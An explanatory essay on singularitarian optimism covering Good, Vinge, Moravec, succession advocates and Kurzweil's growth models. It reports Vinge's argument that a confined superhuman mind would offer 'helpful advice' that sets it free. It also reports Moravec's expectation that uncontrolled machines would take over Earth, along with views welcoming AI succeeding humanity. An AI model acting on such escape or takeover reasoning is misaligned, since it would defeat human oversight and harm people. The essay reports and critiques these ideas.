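# Singularitarian optimism: benevolent superintelligence and the merger of humans with machines

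## What singularitarians believed, and the terms they used

Singularitarian optimism is the view that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves, that this can go very well for humanity, and that people can keep a place in the resulting world by joining their minds to the machines. It emerged in the 1980s and 1990s among roboticists, science-fiction writers and futurists, most of them in the United States. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil developed its best-known versions. Since 2016, the technology executives Elon Musk and Sam Altman have taken up the idea of merging with machines.

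The singularity is a time when greater-than-human intelligence drives change faster than unaided people can follow. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Merger means joining human minds with machine intelligence by using implants, replacing brain tissue, copying a mind into software or, in a loose sense, constantly using machines.

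### Good's intelligence explosion

The core argument is older than the movement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

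He attached a condition: the machine must be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

The first step of Good's argument is hard to dispute, because a machine that beats people at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines. But an explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one at least as easy to find. Suppose that one unit of added ability lets a machine find a further gain of r units, that this gain yields r² more, and so on. If r is one half, the gains add up to two units and the process dies out. If r is one or more, the total keeps growing until it reaches physical limits. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his definition does not determine r, and much of the later dispute about the singularity is in effect about its value.

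Good's paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He expected the first to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he guessed that people would make it in their own image. He thought ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, though he declined to guess what principles they would use. His case for building them does not involve humans merging with machines.

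### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the idea its name. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled in 1958 a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technological progress approaching a singularity in human history, though Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. He gave the full statement ten years later, at a symposium on the science needed for the next thousand years of space exploration. NASA's *Vision 21* record lists both Vinge and Moravec as keynote speakers there.

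Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the end of the human era shortly after. To pin himself down he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it might happen:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
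- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge expected a break in history, rather than faster progress of the familiar kind, because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such experiments at much higher speed would be as far from people as people are from the lower animals. Vinge held that present models of the world would stop working beyond that point. He reported that writers of technically careful science fiction had already run into this problem, as an opaque wall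 across the future that they could not write past. He thought superhuman intelligence was essential to the break, and that without it the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. His dates rested mostly on the steady growth of computer hardware, but a minority of participants at a 1992 workshop had suggested that single neurons may compute far more than most people assumed. If so, he wrote, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. Hardware trends would then flatten in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever wake up. But if the singularity was possible, he thought nobody could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbade the work would only ensure that someone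 else got there first.

Vinge doubted that people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of molecular machines, had proposed confining such devices with rules or physical barriers and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked his readers to imagine themselves confined to a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year of thinking for the prisoners takes about half a minute of their masters' time. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free.

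Vinge called this kind of mind, human in quality but faster, "weakly" superhuman. A "strongly" superhuman mind would also think in better ways. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which might never reach a single human insight even if it ran at very high speed for a thousand years. If confinement fails against a weakly superhuman mind, it has little chance against a strongly superhuman one. He thought built-in rules would work no better, because any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and human competition would favour the more dangerous model.

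Vinge's argument against confinement is weaker than his argument against rules. His example of a person locked in a house works because people want to get out, but he did not argue that an artificial mind would want to. His objection to rules assumes only competition and a real trade-off between safety and ability. He asserted that trade-off without demonstrating it, but the incentive he described is easy to recognise.

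Vernor Vinge saw no way to prevent or confine the singularity, so he looked for a way to influence how it starts. He proposed intelligence amplification, his term for raising the ability of human beings instead of building separate thinking machines. He thought this was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. Evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in people, he reasoned, and building on that ought to be simpler than working out what a mind is and then constructing one from scratch. The approach also appealed to him because people would take part in the transcendence and not merely watch it.

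Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was the safer path, but he admitted that he could not. Amplifying individuals, he wrote, might create "a rather sinister elite". Because people carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them treat competition as deadly, a creature built from scratch might turn out more benign than an enhanced human. He was sure only that amplification might give people more options.

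### Where the word came from

The people who turned these ideas into a cause came largely from transhumanism. In a glossary for fellow enthusiasts, the philosopher Max More (2001) defined transhumanism as the family of philosophies that seek to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form through science and technology. More led one branch of it, the Extropians, who took their name from "extropy", a word coined as the opposite of entropy. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, More first published the journal *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute with a colleague in 1990, and the institute opened an email list in 1991 and began the first transhumanist conferences in 1992. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) presented Extropianism as one "brand" of transhumanist thinking among others.

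The Extropians were a small, playful group with a strong libertarian streak. In a cover story, The Observer (1995) described their T-shirts, special handshake and private vocabulary, and explained that members often took upbeat new names as a first step towards changing themselves. Max More was born Max O'Connor. Another member, Mark Plus, was still using his original name, Mark Potts, when he coined "singularitarian" in 1991 to mean someone who believes in the concept of a singularity.

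The activist sense came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on AI who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Yudkowsky later said, in a remark quoted in the entry on the term at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that Plus had not done much with the word. When Yudkowsky decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for ownership of the word, and Plus agreed. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, then redefined a singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence by technology is desirable "and who works to that end", so believing that a singularity was probable was no longer enough.

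Two more of Yudkowsky's conditions shaped the movement. The singularity had to be a natural event brought about by technology, not a mystical one, and a singularitarian had to want it for all of humanity. His test case for the second condition was a person who expects the first human mind copied into a computer to win everything, and who wants to be that mind and exclude everyone else. Yudkowsky did not count her as a singularitarian, even though she is working towards a singularity. Someone who believed the singularity would exterminate humanity could still be a singularitarian if they accepted sharing that fate.

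Strictly, the 2000 definition did not include a good outcome for humanity. Yudkowsky expressed hope for one under the heading "Apotheosis", but conceded in the same text that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people. The emphasis on securing a good outcome grew stronger as the Singularity Institute turned its attention to Friendly AI, a superintelligence deliberately designed to have goals that are good for humanity. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, a wiki entry last updated in 2013, describes the early sense of the word as a principled stance aimed at a singularity that benefits humanity as a whole. According to the entry, the meaning later loosened. Kurzweil applied the word to himself in his 2005 book, referring to his own vision of technology improving the world, and other people came to use it for anyone who predicts a singularity. The most useful meaning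 lies between the strict and loose ones and describes someone who expects a singularity, thinks it can be good, and wants to help bring it about safely.

### Four claims that need not go together

People who share the word do not all share the same beliefs. The optimism combines four claims:

- Machines will surpass people in nearly every intellectual field.
- Those machines will be humanity's continuation, its children or heirs.
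- People can join them.
- Joining removes the conflict, because no separate human side remains to lose.

Good held only that machines will surpass people, and he relied on the machines' docility for safety. Vinge accepted that people might become superhuman too. The best he could ask for was that humans "would become their own successors", with kind treatment for those who stayed unaltered. But he doubted that this would remove the danger, for the reasons he gave about elites and evolved competitiveness. He also thought that a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could have, once it had grown great enough, with the person it started as.

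A person can also welcome machines as heirs without expecting to join them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that even if any superintelligence were certain to kill everyone, dying in the creation of something better would be less pointless than dying of old age or in a war fought with nanotechnology. The belief that machines may rightly take over, whether or not people join them, is usually called succession. By contrast, the excluded would-be upload in Yudkowsky's test case believes that a person can join the machines, but expects this to leave most of humanity worse off.

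Someone could believe that brain implants will work well and that machine superintelligence will never arrive. Someone could also be sure that machines will surpass us but deny that they will be our continuation in any sense that matters. One reason to deny it is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal.

Merging with machines can end the conflict only if people are able to merge, and this is the only firm dependence among the four claims. People might merge with machines and go on fighting with better weapons, or, if Friendly AI succeeded, reach peace with machines without merging. A good argument for one claim therefore supports the others less than optimists have often supposed.

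### The forms merger can take

Whether humans can plausibly merge with machines depends heavily on what merging means. Proposals range from things that already exist to things nobody knows how to do.

- Constant use of AI leaves the body alone. Vinge thought that, already in 1993, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get a top score on any written intelligence test, and on the loosest view of merger a person who thinks with a computer all day has begun to merge.
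- A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, or writes signals to it, and links it to a computer. Vinge reckoned that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims, and that a connection into the optic nerve might carry about a million. But he warned that adding a fast channel on top of the brain's existing ones would be far harder, and that simply placing a grid of receivers in the brain "certainly won't do it".
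- Nanoscale devices, machines built with molecular precision, would enter the brain in large numbers and work alongside its neurons. Kurzweil made this version popular as part of his law of accelerating returns, the claim that technology speeds up exponentially because each stage builds the tools for the next.
- In gradual replacement, artificial parts take over from the brain's own piece by piece while the person stays awake. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* describes tiny computers that each model one neuron and replace the neurons one after another, so that a brain of flesh shades into a machine without a break in consciousness and without producing a duplicate.
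- Uploading, or whole brain emulation, copies the working structure of a particular brain into software that then runs as that mind. More listed its attractions as easier upgrading of intelligence, self-modification, and a backup in case of accident.

Extropians did not always distinguish copying a brain from replacing it piece by piece. The FAQ uses "uploading" for the piecemeal process, in place of the older "downloading," because the older word suggested a move to a machine with less capacity. The difference between the two processes matters to anyone who wants to survive the procedure, since a copy can exist beside the original brain but a gradual replacement cannot.

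The forms of merger also differ in how they would affect the conflict between humans and machines that merger is meant to end. A person who relies on an AI all day still has her own interests, and the AI may have different ones. A mind running as software is itself a machine, though it may be much slower than the others.

Whether the optimism is justified depends on five questions. Have the forecasts behind the merger been accurate, both for machines and for the technology that would join humans to them? Would AI that grows out of human civilization share human values, as those who call it humanity's child or heir assume? Could human augmentation keep pace with machine intelligence, or would the human part of the merger soon contribute nothing? Could human minds be uploaded before AI becomes superintelligent, so that the first superintelligences began as people? If people did merge with machines,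 would that end the conflict between them?

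## Moravec's case: intelligent machines as humanity's children

Hans Moravec based his case for singularitarian optimism on the claim that intelligent machines will be humanity's heirs. He came to this view as a working engineer. Charles Platt (1995) reported in *Superhumanism*, a profile for Wired, that Moravec spent most of the 1970s trying to teach a robot to find its way across a room. By 1979 he had a machine that succeeded three times out of four and took five hours to travel 90 feet. In 1980 he helped establish the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He made his argument in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999).

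### From genes to culture to machines

Moravec's argument begins with how life acquires information. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from *Mind Children*, he described each human being as the product of a DNA tape holding about a billion bits, which evolution took at least three billion years to select. Nervous systems that can learn made the process faster, because an animal can change its behaviour without growing a new body for every experiment. Example and language then let animals and people pass on their discoveries, and foresight let people reject a bad plan before trying it. Information machinery sped up the process again, until technical society was discovering in years what had taken biological evolution millions of years.

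Culture still needs human bodies to carry it, but Moravec argued in *Mind Children* that this would end once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture would then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA would be "out of a job". He thought machines would also carry culture better than people do. When a person dies, their genes usually survive, reshuffled among relatives, but much of what they learned is lost. Each child has to learn to read from the beginning, whereas engineers can train one machine and copy the result into others.

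He then argued that people should welcome this. In *Robot* he wrote that intelligent machines will grow from us, learn our skills and "share our goals and values", so we can view them as children of our minds. Parents want their children to surpass them and do not regard being outlived as a defeat. *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his online synopsis of *Robot*, concludes that people should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

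In *Mind Children*, Moravec openly describes a world in which cultural change has swept the human race away, "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He denied that this amounted to oblivion, because he thought what mattered about humanity would continue.

The history of information is plausible, but it does not establish that last point. Someone can agree that most human knowledge now sits outside our genes and still think people matter more than the knowledge. Whether the change is a loss depends on what the machines are like, and so on whether they will share our goals.

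### Estimating the brain's computing power

Moravec's dates grew out of a disagreement with his adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. McCarthy thought existing computers were powerful enough for human-level intelligence and the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec came to disagree through his work on robot vision. In the preface to *Robot*, he recalled that his computer needed hours to match the views from two cameras, while human vision does vastly more every tenth of a second.

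To measure the gap, he looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers could already imitate, and chose the retina. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

- A million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on edges or motion in one patch of the image, about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second.
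- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.

The last multiplication is the least certain. In 1989 Moravec noted that the brain has 100,000 times the volume of the retina but only about 1,000 times as many neurons, because retinal neurons are smaller than average. He chose a compromise factor of 10,000, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second. Both figures also assume that brain tissue does about as much computing for its size as retinal tissue.

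An error in this estimate has a limited effect on the forecast, because Moravec believed that computers were improving exponentially. In 1989 he said that the cost of computing fell a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, even a hundredfold error shifts the date by only about thirteen years. His own forecast changed little when he revised the estimate. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his first careful estimate had pointed to a $10,000 computer with the power of a brain by about 2020 or 2030. His later estimate was ten times higher, but costs had begun to fall faster, and he now expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030.

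Moravec tested his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did specialised work equivalent to about 3 trillion instructions a second, roughly a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so he took the near-equal match as support for his estimate. The support is weak because he had no independent measurement of how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess, and a different guess would have supported a different total.

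Moravec's figure estimates the computing power a machine needs to perform as well as a person. It assumes efficient programs that reproduce the overall function of groups of about a thousand neurons, with only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. He conceded that this was probably too little to simulate an actual neuron, so copying a particular person's brain could take far more computing power.

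Powerful enough hardware does not guarantee the right software, but Moravec inferred from the history of AI that progress in the field follows the hardware. Between 1960 and 1990 the power of computers grew a hundred thousandfold, but tighter budgets and cheaper machines kept most AI programs at about a million instructions a second, computing power he compared to an insect's. After 1990 the power available to them doubled yearly, and programs soon began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. He compared the process to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. It had covered arithmetic long ago and had now reached chess, and he expected it to cover the peaks of physical skill and social interaction within another half century.

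*Robot* turned this into a schedule of four generations of general-purpose robots, one per decade from about 2010, with abilities like those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. In the preface, Moravec warned that his time scale was probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run.

### The robot surgeon

Moravec wanted to join humanity's machine children as well as help create them. In *After Life* he complained that a long life loses much of its point if people must spend it while ultra-intelligent machines describe their discoveries to them "in baby-talk". He thought genetic engineering would not help enough, because an improved human would still be made of protein and think with slow neurons, making them "a second-rate kind of robot". Transplanting a brain into a robot body, he thought, would leave its intelligence as limited as before. He used a thought experiment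 to answer whether a mind could leave its brain.

Moravec imagines a robot surgeon operating on a fully conscious patient. The surgeon rests a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres and record the signals passing between the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements to write a program that models this layer, runs it on a computer beside the patient, and adjusts it until its outputs match those of the living tissue almost perfectly.

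The patient then gets a button. While the patient presses it, electrodes replace the layer's signals with the program's. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue, which no longer affects anything, and moves on to the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty. The surgeon lifts out the hand, the old body dies, and after a moment of darkness the patient wakes in a new artificial body, having stayed conscious throughout the replacement.

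The story rests on the view that a person is a pattern, the process going on in a head and body, and not the matter that carries it. Moravec defended this view in *Mind Children* as "pattern-identity". If he is right, the patient survives because the pattern continues at every step. Moving the mind in thin layers makes this persuasive, because no single step looks like a death. But the button lets the patient test only whether the program sends the right signals to the rest of the brain, and critics doubt that this settles whether the same person is still there. The mathematician Roger Penrose (1990) called the vision "horrific" in *Matter Over Mind*, his review of the book for The New York Review of Books.

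Moravec thought a transferred person could think a thousand times faster, make copies of themselves and merge memories with other people. No one mind could hold all of civilisation's knowledge, so people would keep swapping their own skills and memories for better ones. In the long run, he wrote, "you will remember mostly other people's experiences". Concepts of life, death and identity would lose their present meaning. So even on his own account, the procedure lets a person join the machines, but the mind that eventually lives on may have little in common with the person who underwent it.

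### Retirement on Earth

*Robot* also considers people who stay biological. Moravec expected robots to take over essential work, and he proposed that people build "tame" superintelligences to support them for a while, much as some grown children look after elderly parents. He had worked out much of this scheme in an earlier essay, *The Age of Robots* (1993).

Firms run entirely by robots would produce nearly everything. Without intervention, money would concentrate among the owners, so voters would tax the firms and distribute the proceeds as pensions. Governments could do this through existing social security systems by gradually lowering the retirement age to zero. In Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec said that despite his "free-market reflexes" he saw redistribution as the only answer, since even the best human workers could not compete with the machines.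 He wanted international rules requiring robot companies to pay taxes to the local population wherever they settled.

Moravec thought people would take well to idleness. He believed that hunter-gatherers in good locations had lived in a similar way, and he pointed to the Gulf oil states, where most citizens seemed content to live on wealth that others produced. Humans would keep control because robots could not vote. Engineers would also build laws into the firms' software, including a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for robots, antitrust provisions to break up companies that grew too large, and a duty to act together against outlaws.

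Moravec feared that people who had become robots might trample the planet, so he would have let people on Earth improve their biology only within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up legal status as a human being, including the pension and the vote, and leave Earth with a severance payment. He called these people "Exes", a name he also gave to companies in space that had escaped their owners' control. Merging would therefore not reconcile people and machines on Earth, because those who merged would have to leave and would be classed with the machines.

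Moravec did not expect the arrangement to last. When Platt objected that a system of rules policing other rules looked unstable, he agreed, and said that crafting the machines and the laws governing them would be "the most important thing humanity ever does". Beyond Earth, the "wild" intelligences would compete and improve without supervision, and would eventually want the planet. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he told Platt, though he predicted the takeover would be swift and painless. He hoped the machines would then recreate human civilisation in simulation, out of interest in their origins.

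### Why would the machines be like their parents?

Human children largely come to resemble their parents without the parents having to arrange it. They inherit nearly the same kind of brain, with the same capacity for fear, affection and pity, and they grow up among people. A machine gets none of this automatically, so Moravec's argument needs a substitute, and he suggested several.

He told Platt that robots will learn everything they know from us and that their goals will imitate ours. But a robot can learn what people value without valuing it. In Moravec's own designs, one set of modules predicts the world and a separate, much simpler set decides which outcomes are desirable. A robot might predict that breaking a vase will make its owner angry, but it avoids breaking the vase only if an engineer has connected that prediction to a signal of trouble. In *After Life* he described adding such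 a connection, so that a robot would respond kindly to human distress. If kindness depends on that engineering, machines do not inherit it just by growing up in our civilisation.

The built-in laws raise the same difficulty. Moravec had few qualms about keeping very superior machines in bondage, because engineers could construct a robot "to enjoy the role". If they can do that, being made by people does not fix a machine's goals, which could be quite unlike human ones. The laws might work while humans write and can check them, but Moravec expected them to matter less and less in space, as the Exes redesigned themselves without human voters.

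Moravec relied on reputation to restrain the wild machines. He argued that superintelligences that live indefinitely and remember billions of partners would prosper more easily if others trusted them, and that former humans would have no reason to choose to become psychopaths. This gives the machines a reason to deal honestly with one another, but much less reason to be decent to biological humans, who would have little to offer and could do little to punish a betrayal. Moravec also thought that natural selection would ultimately determine which machines survived, and that an entity that fell behind its neighbours was likely to be eaten.

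The comparison is also flawed because parents usually die of causes unrelated to their children, so a child takes nothing from them by outliving them. Moravec told Platt that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation means the extinction of its parents, but he also expected the machines to take over a planet where people were still living.

Moravec could have welcomed the outcome without comparing the machines to children. He asked Platt whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera", and he valued the expansion of mind for its own sake. On that view it matters less whether the machines share our values, but only people who already care more about how much intelligence there is than about what happens to humanity would find the argument persuasive. The critics Platt quoted did not share that priority. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist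 at MIT, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

### Succession after Moravec

The best-known dispute about machines succeeding humans was a long argument at a party between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. According to the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and accused Musk of being "speciesist" for treating silicon-based life as inferior. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk (2023) and a 2023 New York Times report describe a similar argument at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley, though Isaacson dates it to 2013 and the newspaper to 2015. In Isaacson's account, Musk replied that he was pro-human. Most of what the public knows about Page's view comes from Musk and other guests, and none of these accounts gives Page's reasons in much detail.

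Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), has made the argument in public and under his own name. He gave a talk called *AI Succession* in Shanghai in 2023, in which he argued that people should prepare for succession and not resist it. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he gave four reasons why he thinks it inevitable:

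- No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent agents tend to gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will pass to AI or to people whom AI has augmented, which allows for merger. Unlike Moravec's argument, his does not require the machines to share human goals. But even if this transfer of power is inevitable, it could still be terrible. Sutton thought people could partly choose whether to regard the machines as offspring and take pride in them, or as alien and be horrified. This returns to the family comparison without adding a reason to believe it. His first premise is also political, and holds only while governments fail to agree.

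Daniel Faggella, founder of the AI research company Emerj, sets a stricter condition than Moravec, who assumed that whatever people build will deserve to inherit. Faggella uses the phrase "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that a person would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. In June 2025 he brought researchers and technologists together in San Francisco to discuss the idea. He considers consciousness and the capacity to keep developing new forms of life and value essential. But there is no reliable test yet for consciousness in a machine, so nobody could confirm that a successor was worthy.

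In October 2025 the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a different criticism of the movement in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on LessWrong. He argued that belief in succession spreads partly because it relieves an inner conflict for people building a technology they think might end humanity. If the successors are our rightful heirs, the builders need not see themselves as doing something terrible. This may well explain some of the idea's appeal in the AI industry, but it doesn't show that Sutton's premises are wrong, since people can have good reasons for a belief that also comforts them.

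## Kurzweil's case: accelerating progress ends in merger

Ray Kurzweil made much the same forecasts as Moravec, an expert reader of Kurzweil's best-known book, but drew a different conclusion about humanity's future. Moravec expected people to hand the world over to their mechanical children, whereas Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines, so that the intelligence that surpasses present-day humans will still be human.

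Kurzweil is an American inventor whose companies built early commercial systems for reading print aloud, recognising speech and imitating a grand piano. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalled noticing in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, not because they can't be made to work. He began to model how quickly electronics, communications and data storage were improving so he could design products for the world that would exist when they were ready.

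### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, set out the theory behind his dates. He thought most forecasters made the same mistake. They look at how much changed in the last ten years and expect about as much change in the next ten. An exponential curve looks straight over a short stretch, so the mistake is easy to make. His own theory runs as follows:

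- An evolutionary process uses the best methods of one stage to create the next, so it speeds up. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's.
- As the process becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources, so the rate of growth itself grows.
- Any one method, which he calls a paradigm, eventually runs out of room. Its progress is slow at first, then fast, and then flat.
- When a paradigm runs out, a new one replaces it, and the overall growth continues.

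Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. The first cells took billions of years to appear, the basic animal body plans took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Early people needed tens of thousands of years to master sharp edges, fire and the wheel. He wrote that major changes now took only a few years.

Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his line curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

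The trend had also continued through several changes of technology, from electromechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that engineers regularly double the number of transistors on a chip, describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

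The claim that a new paradigm always takes over is the weakest part of the theory. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) explained that engineers come under pressure to find the next paradigm when they see the current one ending. But pressure does not guarantee that a better method exists. Airlines would gain from faster aircraft, yet passenger jets fly at about the speed they reached in the 1960s. This doesn't refute the computing trend, but it counts against Kurzweil's 2001 claim that the law covers all technology.

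Kurzweil also answered the objection that exponential growth always exhausts its resources, as rabbits do on a new continent. He argued that technology draws on its own accumulated tools and on the variety of ideas and market conditions around it, and that neither is close to running out. He accepted that matter and energy ultimately limit computing, but he did not think civilisation would approach that limit this century.

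### The model behind the law

Kurzweil also expressed the theory in equations. In Kurzweil's notation, V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. He makes two assumptions:

- V = C₁ × W, so computing power rises in proportion to knowledge.
- W = C₂ × ∫V dt, so knowledge accumulates, and the amount people add at each moment is proportional to the computing power they have.

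Together these make knowledge grow at a rate proportional to itself, as money does at compound interest. The growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. But the doubling time across his 49 machines shrank, so he added a third quantity, N, for the amount people spend on computation. N also grows exponentially, and knowledge now grows at a rate proportional to N × V. Growing budgets therefore keep shortening the doubling time.

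Kurzweil calls the outcome a double exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The solution he prints is not one. It puts t squared in the exponent, which would make the growth rate rise by the same amount each year and not by the same percentage. Solving his equations correctly does give a double exponential, with W proportional to exp[(k/g) × e^(gt)], where g is the growth rate of spending and k is a constant. So the slip does not affect his conclusion. The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century data also has the right form:

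calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This gives one hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second in 1900 and about 2.5 billion in 2000. The implied doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to a little over one year in 2000 and about eight months in 2050.

Kurzweil's first assumption, that computing power is proportional to knowledge, matters more than the printing error. He thought it conservative because separate inventions usually multiply one another's effects. That is a fair point about existing inventions, but the next ones may be harder to find. If computing power rose only with the square root of knowledge, it would grow linearly under constant spending. If spending grew exponentially, computing power would too, but only as fast as the spending, and it would slow down once budgets stopped growing. A long run of exponential growth therefore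 does not show that the feedback between knowledge and computing power is as strong as Kurzweil assumed. Good left the strength of this feedback open in his argument for an intelligence explosion, and Kurzweil assumed an answer in his equations without establishing it.

He needed an estimate of the brain's computing power to turn the curve into dates. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. On the fitted curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power around 2023 and the computing power of ten billion human brains around 2049.

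As with Moravec's forecast, even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would change these dates only slightly. A thousandfold underestimate would delay the first by about nine years. A less obvious assumption is that, from 2000 onwards, Kurzweil counts a simpler kind of calculation, suited to imitating neurons, which he says costs at least 100 times less than the ordinary kind. By his own reckoning, this brings the dates forward by about six years. His dates have also varied. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), he predicted that $1,000 would buy the power of all human brains in 2055.

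### A hundred years of progress in twenty-five

Kurzweil applied the same thinking to technology as a whole. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded from this that people would see a century of progress, measured at the year-2000 rate, in 25 years, and about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century.

He does not show how he calculated either figure, but both can be reproduced by assuming that the rate of progress doubles at the start of each decade. The first decade then brings 20 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. The second brings 40, and the first half of the third brings another 40, which makes 100 years of progress in 25 years. Over the whole century, the total is 20 + 40 + 80 and so on up to 10,240, or 20,460 years.

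This method overstates progress, because it credits each whole decade with a speed that a steady rise would reach only at the decade's end. If the rate rises smoothly, T years bring (10/ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1) years of progress, or about 67 in the first 25 years and about 14,800 in the century. The first hundred years of progress would take about 30 years. Kurzweil also believed that the doubling time was itself shrinking, which would raise these totals. Either way, the twenty-first century would bring far more progress than the twentieth, so his main point still holds.

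A year of progress is harder to define than calculations per second per dollar, because Kurzweil measures general progress by the time between major breakthroughs, and someone has to decide what counts as one. In 2005, he tried to show that the acceleration did not depend on his own choices by plotting fifteen lists of key events in the history of life and technology, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. He found the same smooth acceleration in all of them. The physicist Theodore Modis grouped the events into 28 clusters and got the same pattern.

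This is weaker evidence than it looks. The lists were all compiled in recent times, and people naturally divide the recent past more finely than the distant past. A list with one entry for the origin of animal body plans and separate entries for the telephone, the computer and the personal computer will show acceleration whatever the real rate of change. Combining fifteen lists doesn't remove this bias, because all the compilers share it.

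### The software of intelligence

Kurzweil accepted that a computer as powerful as a brain would not automatically think like one. In 2001 and 2005 he expected engineers to develop the software for this mainly by studying the brain and copying its methods. They would first slice and scan preserved brains, and later send nanobots the size of blood cells through the capillaries to record living brains from inside.

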